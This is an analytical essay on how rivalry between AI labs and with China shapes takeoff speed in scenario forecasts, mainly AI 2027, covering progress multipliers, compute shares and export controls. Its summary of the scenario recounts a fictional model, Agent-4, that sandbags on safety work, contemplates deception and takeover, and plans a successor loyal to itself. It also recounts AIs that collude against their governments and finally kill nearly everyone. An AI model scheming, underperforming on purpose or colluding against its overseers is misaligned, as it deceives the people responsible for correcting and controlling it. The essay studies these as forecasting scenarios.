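# How close competition between AI labs and with China shapes takeoff speed in scenario forecasts

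## What takeoff speed and a close race mean in scenario forecasts

Several AI companies aim to build AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, and they already use AI to speed up their own research. If AI helps enough, each generation could build its successor faster than the one before did. Forecasters call the period when this happens takeoff. It begins when AI automates AI research and ends when AI far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. Takeoff might last months or decades. Its length matters because developers and governments would have only that long to notice and correct problems. Many forecasters expect competition to shorten takeoff, since a company with a rival close behind has reason to hurry, spend less on safety and refuse to stop.

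### One story out of many

Much of this debate takes place in scenario forecasts, which are detailed stories of one possible future, meant to be plausible and usually backed by numerical estimates. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company as it advances from coding assistants to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task), with a Chinese project close behind.

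The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting nonprofit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. His colleague Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to the project's *About Us* page. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it out and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour simulations in which a group plays through the arrival of advanced AI.

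A scenario commits to one outcome, while a probability estimate spreads belief over many. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP, Lifland said that a vaguer story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something to argue with. An author who always picks the most likely next event can also leave out events that are more likely than not to happen at some point. For example, if each month carries a 3% chance of something drastic, this author will write two quiet years, even though the chance of at least one drastic event in that time is 52%.

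The 2027 in the title was the authors' single most likely year when they published, and their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The spread around those medians was very wide. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, even odds by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. A single scenario cannot cover that range, so showing that one of its events is unlikely does little to weaken it. Critics would do better to challenge the mechanism that drives the events, which here is the claim that a narrow gap makes the leader hurry.

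Some scenarios are proposals rather than predictions, including the project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox of the 80,000 Hours Podcast describe its aim as replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. According to Lawfare, its authors call their method "scenario scrutiny," which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. Cooperation between governments in the story is therefore not evidence that real governments would cooperate.

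### Timeline and takeoff speed

A timeline is the forecast date of a milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly a later milestone follows the starting one. In *AI 2027*, takeoff starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. If both dates were two years later, the timeline would change but takeoff would be just as fast. If the superhuman coder still arrived in March 2027 but superintelligence came in March 2030, takeoff would take four times as long.

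Forecasters' revisions can change the timeline, the takeoff speed, or both. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is a change of timeline. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to a preliminary 75%. At 65%, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting longer than in the scenario. Opinions have since moved towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that can do all AI research by the end of 2027 at a little under one half. He was disagreeing with the AI Futures Project, which was more confident.

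When takeoff starts and how fast it goes may be linked. Lifland expects an early start to go with a fast takeoff, because if automating coding turns out to need little compute (computing power for training, running and experimenting with AI) and few new ideas, the remaining steps probably need little too. Kokotajlo is less sure, because on a long timeline vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by the time takeoff begins, and it could then go extremely fast. Anything that brings the start forward could therefore, in principle, slow the takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a school of thought, which it traces to OpenAI's strategy, that would like AI to arrive early and then improve gradually.

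### The progress multiplier

AI improves because developers use more compute and find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better algorithms as those that need less compute to reach a given level of capability. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, combines both gains into "effective compute". If developers double their compute and their algorithms need half as much for the same capability, effective compute quadruples.

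The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing two versions of the leading company, one that uses AI in its research and one that doesn't, with neither allowed to add much compute. If the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as in N weeks without it, the multiplier is N. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes up research time, including waiting for experiments to finish, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding about 100 times faster would yield a multiplier of only about 5.

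Take a multiplier of 10. One month now brings ten months of algorithmic progress. But suppose that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from added compute, and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Total progress then runs at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the normal speed,

which the AI Futures Project rounds to about 5. The even split is an assumption about recent history, though a common one; Davidson and Houlden use it as well in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. If algorithms accounted for two thirds, the answer would be 7.

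Forecasters calculate takeoff speed by dividing the time human researchers would need by the multiplier. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a step that would take human researchers three years takes three fifths of a year with a multiplier of 5.

The multiplier compares AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones facing the same problems. Those problems get harder as the easy ideas run out, so a multiplier of 10 does not mean that algorithms will keep improving ten times as fast as they do today. The AI Futures Project's early timelines model mistakenly treated a constant multiplier of 2 as a permanent doubling of the growth rate. Correcting this was one reason the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later in the December 2025 model, which also renamed the multiplier "AI R&D uplift".

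### Two measures of a lead

A lead can be measured in calendar time or in research progress. A lead in months is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A lead in research progress is the time human researchers alone would need to close the same gap, which equals the lead in months multiplied by the leader's progress multiplier over that period. A three-month lead is therefore three months of human research on algorithms if the leader had no AI help, and two and a half years if its multiplier was 10.

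In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that if AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years could be worth what a thirty-year lead was worth then, perhaps enough to dominate the world. He still thought so when he wrote *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, but he withdrew his argument that such a lead would last, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He gives the example of two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing while the time gap stays the same, so whether the race looks close depends on whether the lead is measured in distance or time.

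(Kokotajlo's stopwatch runs forwards: he counts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. That matches the backward count only if the follower will cover the ground as fast as the leader did.)

### Two races

*AI 2027* describes its fictional company as being in "twin arms races", one against other American labs and one against China. American labs buy from the same chip suppliers, hire from the same pool of people and answer to the same government. A single law could slow all of them, but no one government can do that to both the United States and China.

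China also faces export controls, the American and allied limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. These controls restrict compute but do much less to stop capability from spreading between developers in other ways, such as theft and distillation. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the research behind it. A thief could copy in hours a model that took many months to develop, but would still need chips to run it at scale. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it needs access only to the stronger model's answers. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model in-house, but the weights could still be stolen.

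Confusing the race between American labs with the race between the US and China leads to wrong conclusions about how long a leader can pause without losing its lead. Suppose a lab is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and a year ahead of anyone in China. If it pauses for three months, the competitor overtakes it, but the American lead over China only falls from twelve months to eleven because the competitor keeps working. If a law makes every American lab pause for three months, the labs keep their order and the American lead over China shrinks by up to three months.

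### Three routes from rivalry to speed

Rivalry could change the pace of AI progress by raising total spending on compute, shifting compute and the best models towards internal research, and making competitors unwilling to pause.

Higher spending mainly brings the timeline forward. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a simple model of why. Its measure of capability, Y, is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The model has two equations:

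Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The first equation says that capability depends on effective compute. The second says that algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Under steady growth, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so compute drives progress both directly and through experiments. Combined with some regularities in past data, this makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute, so milestones arrive sooner if competition makes companies buy chips faster.

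Once takeoff is under way, the same money has less effect. If rivalry doubles the growth rate of compute before automation, the sum above rises from 1 to 1.5, and further once the extra experiments produce results. At a multiplier of 10, the same doubling raises it from 5.5 to 6, or about 9%. That somewhat understates the effect, because automated researchers also need compute for their experiments, and in some runs of the AI Futures Project's model takeoff stalls until more chips arrive. However, these models depend on the leading developer's compute, and rivalry that raises the total but splits it among five companies may not give any one of them more.

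A shift towards internal research can speed up takeoff because it frees chips from serving customers to run experiments, and models that work as researchers inside the company raise the multiplier. In *AI 2027* the leading company concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, and holds back its strongest models, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. But closer competition may not always push companies this way. Lifland told AXRP that a tighter race between companies would probably narrow the gap between their internal models and what the public can see. The likely reason is that a lab that withholds its best model loses customers to one that does not. The economists Erdil and Barnett expect most of the value of AI to come from broad use in the economy, and if they are right, a company in a close race might well give its chips to customers first. Kokotajlo and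 Lifland reply that companies have strong incentives to automate their own research early. The race with China may encourage secrecy, for fear of copying, while competition among American companies forces releases.

The effect of a lost pause depends on when the pause would have come. A pause before AI automates research delays the timeline, while a later one lengthens takeoff. *AI 2027* places its decision about pausing in the later period, because the alarming evidence about the AI's goals appears only then. The size of the lead matters most at this stage. A leader whose rival is a year behind still has reason to buy more chips, but it can stop for several months and stay in front, which it couldn't do if the rival were only a month behind. Lifland recalled that he and his coauthors tried for some time to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

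There is a little evidence on how much of its lead people expect a company to give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo took a show of hands at a talk to about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its competitors a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would sacrifice to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead. This was an informal vote by one audience, and companies may not act as the audience expected. If the answers are right, a company would spend about one month on extra caution, in a period when a month might bring ten or more months of algorithmic progress.

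## AI 2027: a Chinese project two months behind

In *AI 2027*, the leading company has an even smaller lead than Kokotajlo's audience expected. When its safety researchers begin to suspect that their newest model is working against them, a Chinese project is two months behind, down from six months a year earlier. The narrow lead becomes a main argument against stopping.

### How the gap narrows

AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one DeepCent. In late 2025, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, a range the AI Futures Project has since judged too wide. By early 2026, OpenBrain's own models have raised its progress multiplier to 1.5.

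OpenBrain's success makes it a target for theft, because anyone who stole its best model could also speed up their own research by nearly 50%. About 5% of its staff work on security, and they are good at it, but the company is in a hurry to stay ahead and rarely lets them introduce measures that would slow research down. This leaves it vulnerable to a theft that would help its rival narrow the gap.

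In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, much of it in smuggled, older or Chinese-made chips, and DeepCent is six months behind. China's leader has always distrusted software companies, but he now commits the country to AI. Over the next year the best Chinese researchers merge into a single project under DeepCent and share their ideas, data and compute. The project starts with almost half of China's AI compute and receives more than 80% of the country's new chips. China still keeps falling further behind on algorithms, because its researchers have weaker models to help them.

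By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company would rather use it for research. In February China steals the weights, which gives DeepCent a research assistant it could not yet have built. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. The United States and China both move forces around Taiwan. Lifland told AXRP that China had been well behind until the theft, and that the theft intensified the arms race by making it closer.

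In May, the government responds to the theft by requiring security clearances for everyone who handles OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners lose their positions, as do people sympathetic to AI safety, whom officials see as likely whistleblowers. The requirement is meant to stop Chinese spying, but it also removes some of the staff most likely to object to going faster.

Unlike competition with China, competition among American companies determines what the public gets and when, but has little visible effect on the pace of research inside OpenBrain. Twice in 2026 the other companies come close to matching what OpenBrain sells, and each time OpenBrain releases something better or cheaper. In July 2027 they release systems approaching what OpenBrain had in January. Seeing that they are losing, they ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the President takes OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain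 then releases a small version of Agent-3, its latest model, after giving outside testers one week with it. Their first results suggest that it is extremely dangerous.

By August the White House believes it must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. It tightens export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and draws up plans to hand the other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain or, as a last resort, to attack Chinese data centres. Officials also consider an arms control treaty, but most would rather lengthen the American lead, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats fail. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and China 10%. DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so its two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of human research. AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen from here,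 since China has lost its last spy and will have to train its own models.

### The argument over Agent-4

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, which make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest. It now intends to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

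The staff have only hints of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety problems, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they look bad.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it can run more tests. Meanwhile, the older Agent-3 would design a new model that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and China's DeepCent is just two months behind. If America alone stopped, China might take the lead and, with it, control over the future.

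In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears the same arguments. Those who want to stop point out that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a model they may not be able to trust. Their opponents reply that nobody has proved anything and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The United States could slow down without losing its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a treaty at the last minute, and both seem far-fetched. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

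The short lead also raises the standard of proof for stopping. With a longer lead, OpenBrain could stop just to check whether its suspicions were right. Instead, it feels it has to know before it stops, even though stopping is the best way to find out.

Only the race with China matters in this argument. The other American companies were about six months behind in July, and nobody on the committee mentions them. DeepCent is close largely because it stole Agent-2, so better security in February might have left a large enough lead to pause in October. China is also among the countries that publicly demand a pause after the leak, but the committee has no way of knowing whether China means it.

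### Two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, which the authors wrote first and thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China is desperate for a slowdown that both sides would keep to. Its leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and his safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. Superintelligence arrives in December. During 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side that the other is building terrible weapons, and both countries put AI in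 charge of factories and arms. The two AIs then arrange a peace that suits them both, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

OpenBrain's decision in November undermines the argument that won the October vote, which was that its lead over China was too short to risk. By November the lead is longer and China is offering to stop as well, but OpenBrain's leaders treat their lead as a reason to continue. Fear of losing can explain the October decision, but the November decision comes from a wish to win, and a longer lead would not have changed that.

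In the slowdown ending, the vote is also 6–4, but in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their answers, and the company shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so it cannot plot without someone noticing. It is also a much less useful researcher, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

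In AI 2027, OpenBrain spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which its researchers have managed to align and which is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain has therefore lost about three months, more than its original two-month lead.

To restore OpenBrain's lead, the President uses emergency powers in November to close the AI projects of its five largest American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project, because they want to keep some power and are more skeptical of OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. By February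 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

OpenBrain then stops being careful. China wants a mutual slowdown in this ending too, and is considering war if it can't get one. The two governments have ways to check each other's compliance, but neither fully trusts these methods or wants to be seen giving in. The President decides to outbuild China instead. When superintelligence arrives in April 2028, some staff beg for more time, but there is none because DeepCent is close behind. Kokotajlo's audience guessed that a company would give up a third of its lead for safety, but OpenBrain gives up all of it and goes back to racing as soon as it has a new lead.

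DeepCent, meanwhile, faces the same problem. It suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a safety method that is supposed to require very little sacrifice. The method fails, and the Chinese AI secretly makes a deal with the American AI that betrays its own government. The story ends with a world government under American control.

In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts thirteen months in the slowdown ending and nine in the race ending. That four-month difference is the closest thing in the scenario to an estimate of how much refusing to pause shortens takeoff. It probably understates the effect, because OpenBrain still races for much of the slowdown ending and has two and a half times as much compute as it would otherwise have had.

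### The takeoff forecast

The story's dates are based on a numerical forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, which has two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher.

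For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the time human researchers would need by the multiplier, which rises along the way. They assume that no hardware is added and that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Date in race ending | Median forecast (80% range) | Human-only time to next milestone (80% range) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
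| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

Humans would need 19 years, or 228 months, to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher. At a constant multiplier of 25 that would take about nine months, and at 250 it would take less than one. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, and the simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or between three and four months.

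The multipliers are largely guesswork. To get 25 for the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster. The company's compute stays the same, so each hour of a researcher's thinking gets a thirtieth as much of it. They estimate from informal polls that this cuts the gain from 30 to about 7. They multiply by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then roughly halve the result to about 26, because near-identical copies will share blind spots. A survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, after some adjustment, gave 24. A third method gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

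The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the story's dates. Lifland told AXRP that doubling or halving the speed of the story's takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting.

The forecast's median date for superintelligence, April 2028, is also when it arrives in the slowdown ending, even though the forecast includes no pause and OpenBrain gives up its whole lead for safety in that ending. Superintelligence arrives four months apart in the two endings, which is a small difference given that the forecast's 80% range for takeoff runs from three months to more than seventy years.

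### Where rivalry enters the numbers

The forecast's main inputs are the time humans would need for each step and how much AI speeds up the work. None of them represents a rival, and there is no variable for the size of a lead, money spent on safety or the chance of a pause. The table would be the same if DeepCent were two years behind instead of two months.

Competition could still affect the inputs indirectly, for example by making companies buy more chips. But Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed throughout the takeoff and say they had no time to model growth in compute. Any effect of rivalry on spending would have to come through the trend they used to set the company's starting compute. They also assume that the company spends about 5% of its compute on running automated researchers, whatever its competitors do.

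AI 2027 deliberately leaves out pauses. In its definition of the multiplier, the leading project "progresses as normal", and its separate forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive explicitly assumes that no government or company chooses to slow down. The team used judgement to adjust its final dates for outside influences such as geopolitics, but those dates are for the start of takeoff, not its length.

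In these forecasts, the speed of takeoff comes from automated research. Competition matters only because it keeps companies from slowing down. A company with no competitors would reach superintelligence just as soon as OpenBrain does if it had the same compute and no wish to stop.

Rivalry can take away time that the leader would otherwise have spent on caution. Its effect is as large as the delay that would have happened without it, which might be four months, several years or nothing. Even without a rival, a company might refuse to stop because it wants money or glory, or because it doesn't believe in the danger. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain's leaders are all too easily convinced that they have fixed Agent-4, and people who want to believe that can do so without a Chinese rival. Evidence that the race is close is therefore not enough to show that takeoff will be fast. There must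 also be reason to think that the leader would have slowed down if it had been further ahead.

Rivalry also slows progress in places. In the slowdown ending, the two sides hack each other, and their own security precautions slow both down. OpenBrain also loses some useful staff because of security clearances. China's theft of Agent-2 speeds up the Chinese project but only gives OpenBrain a stronger reason to hurry.

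Arguably, the story and the forecast are meant to work together. The forecast gives the length of takeoff if nobody stops, and the story explains why nobody does. In that case, the claim about rivalry rests on the story and not on the figures in the table. The story in turn relies on the authors' judgement about how executives and officials would behave, which they formed partly by watching people play through the situation in tabletop exercises.

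### Why a longer slowdown was hard to write

Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team wrote the slowdown ending to see what success would look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of disaster. It starts from the same point as the race ending, with the same suspect model and the same rival.

The AI 2027 team saw a weakness in its slowdown ending, which goes well only if two or three months are enough to work out how to align a superhuman AI. The team gave up on a version with a longer slowdown, which was meant to work even if alignment took more time. According to Lifland, a slowdown long enough to be safe required assumptions about how countries would behave that the team could not believe. In the shorter version, OpenBrain's researchers think that their AI is probably aligned but have no time to make sure, and they turn out to be right.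 Asked whether humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should, Lifland said yes. He called the pace very uncomfortably fast even with the extra months.

This result reflects the scenario's starting point more than it shows how slowdowns work in general. By October 2027 in *AI 2027*, China is two months behind and has a stolen model, and American diplomats have ignored its approaches. From there, a long pause means either letting China take the lead or reaching an agreement within weeks. A scenario that branched earlier, before the theft or in August when China first asked for talks, would have had more room for a long pause. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the same project, takes that route, and governments in it agree to slow down.

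The failed drafts are also weak evidence about real governments. A few well-informed people wanted to find a believable path to a longer slowdown and could not. Their failure is some evidence against such a path, but they judged plausibility by the same political assumptions that had produced the race ending.

### A warning about China

Some critics think the story makes a race more likely. The writer Se Gyges argues that, whatever its intent, people read *AI 2027* as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The contest with DeepCent drives most of the plot, and only an American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and making sure America wins look like the same thing. Se Gyges adds that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will never choose the pause.

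Se Gyges's main example is JD Vance, the American vice president, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. This is very close to the argument that wins the vote in the race ending.

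The AI Futures Project states at the start of AI 2027 that the scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation, and that it hopes the scenario won't come true. Where the story splits, the group writes that slowing down is a better choice than racing, but that it does not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. Kokotajlo has since said that the government in the story is incompetent and influenced by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would act differently.

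The plot supports their main point. In the race ending, America wins and almost everyone dies. The only AI that does what its makers want comes from a company that gave up its lead to build it. China asks for a slowdown in both endings, and America refuses or lets the talks fail. Vance's answer may also have come from something other than *AI 2027*, since American officials had talked about new technology as a contest with China for years. He did treat a pause as possible.

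But explaining what AI 2027 was meant to say doesn't answer a complaint about what readers took from it. A careful reader could also draw a hawkish lesson from the slowdown ending. Caution works there because the government gives one company five times as much compute as China has, which lets the company regain the lead it lost by slowing down. A reader who takes this seriously might well conclude that America should tighten export controls and build faster now, so that it has enough of a lead to be careful later.

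## The case that chips keep China behind

Many readers of *AI 2027* complained that it made China too weak. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just impressed the field with cheap models nearly as good as the best American ones, and China trains more scientists and has far more electricity than the United States. In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied that China would still be three to six months behind through 2028 because it cannot get enough chips. The best chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on equipment from America and its allies. Since 2022 the United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China, although many still get there through smuggling and legal loopholes.

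### From five times the chips to a few months

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's chips suitable for advanced AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to last through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and export controls raised the price of their compute by about 60%.

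America's fivefold advantage in chips is divided among several companies. Google had perhaps 15% of the world's chips and used some of them for other things. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the forecast, China has 15% of world compute. It starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10 of those 15 percentage points into one national project. American companies stay separate, and the largest has 15 to 20% of world compute, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

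The post doesn't show how this ratio becomes three to six months, but a growth rate from an earlier document gets close. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on chips that accompanies *AI 2027*, expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year. If that company has R times as much compute as the Chinese project, it had the Chinese project's present amount

12 × ln R / ln 3.4

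months ago. That comes to 4 months when R is 1.5 and 7 months when R is 2. The full national ratio of 5 would give 16 months. China's lag is short in this forecast mainly because China pools its chips and America doesn't. If China pooled only 5 points, the lag would be 11 to 14 months.

As of December 2026 there is no public sign of a pooled Chinese project. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes some Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips abroad and others adapting to chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

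The formula considers only chips, so it predicts too large a gap. OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek, which would have put DeepSeek 16 to 23 months behind. But the AI Futures Project thought that all the big companies in both countries were within about a year of one another. It attributes the smaller gap to how fast ideas spread between labs.

*AI 2027* gives China 12% of world compute in mid-2026, whereas the later post starts from 15%, a rounded national figure for 2024. Dean, who wrote the forecast behind *AI 2027*, puts China's share at 14% at the end of 2024. He estimates that China's four largest internet companies own 9% of the world's AI compute, and adds half of what the rest of the world owns, since much of that is in Malaysia and Singapore and probably serves Chinese customers. He expects China's share to fall to about 13% by the end of 2027, with 90% of it in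 the national project, which gives the project 12%. So 12% is China's total in the story and the project's share in Dean's forecast. A project with 12% instead of 10% would be less than two months closer to an American leader with 20%.

Dean also forecast how much compute each company would use to develop advanced AI, taking OpenAI as the leader for the sake of illustration.

| Developer | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
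|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% |

By the same formula, Google would be about two months behind OpenAI, and China would be about five months behind even after pooling nearly all its compute. On compute alone, the leading American company's closest competitor is therefore another American company.

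### Talent, energy and home-made chips

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China better researchers overall, because American labs recruit worldwide. It also thinks that neither country can get far ahead on algorithms while companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's staff. It attributes much of DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before export controls took effect. Early reports put DeepSeek's training budget at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project thinks the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion.

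Its main argument is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, which is why a thousandfold increase in researchers yields a multiplier of only 25 in its takeoff forecast. It argues that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would therefore make very little difference.

This dismisses talent too quickly. If research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies a power of 0.47. Two to four times the talent would then make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which matters against a rival with only 1.5 to 2 times the compute. A better argument for discounting talent is that the advantage would fade during takeoff, because once AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on how many chips a project can spare to run them.

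The AI Futures Project concedes that China has a big advantage in energy, but expects America to find enough power for its chips through 2028. Dean forecast that American AI data centres would need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. The expectation of enough power now looks optimistic. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), from the University of Washington, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028, even counting the gas turbines that data centres install for themselves. China has about 3,400 gigawatts of capacity, about two and a half times the American total, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024.

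A shortage on that scale would delay many American data centres. But a country with five times China's chips could leave half switched off and still run two and a half times as many as China does. The leading company, which Dean expected to need 10 gigawatts, could probably outbid others for power. Smaller American labs would run short of power first, so the shortage would widen the gaps among American companies before it helped China much.

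The AI Futures Project expects China to produce significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls badly. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. Either date is too late to help China in a takeoff in 2027 or 2028. If takeoff comes in the 2030s instead, the AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position, with its own chips and plenty of electricity to run them.

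That is a large concession, because if AI fully automated coding in mid-2032, Lifland's median forecast as of December 2025, takeoff might well begin after America's advantage had started to fade. The earlier dates that forecasters now favour strengthen the case for an American lead, even with no change in who has the chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement of chip export controls could decide whether America has a slight lead in 2027 that nearly vanishes by 2030, or a strong one that lasts beyond 2035. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had a budget of only about $200 million. The AI Futures Project would rather both countries stopped racing, but it recommends strict controls to people whose main concern is beating China.

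### Anthropic's two futures

A year later, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and one of the American competitors, made a similar case. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition with China might look in 2028.

In the first scenario, American policymakers have cracked down on chip smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centres, closed gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and made it harder for Chinese labs to distil American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match what American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the US government leaves these gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

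The AI Futures Project starts from roughly the situation that Anthropic describes as a bad future, in which China lags the US by a few months. Anthropic calls that lag "neck-and-neck," while the AI Futures Project counts it as an American win.

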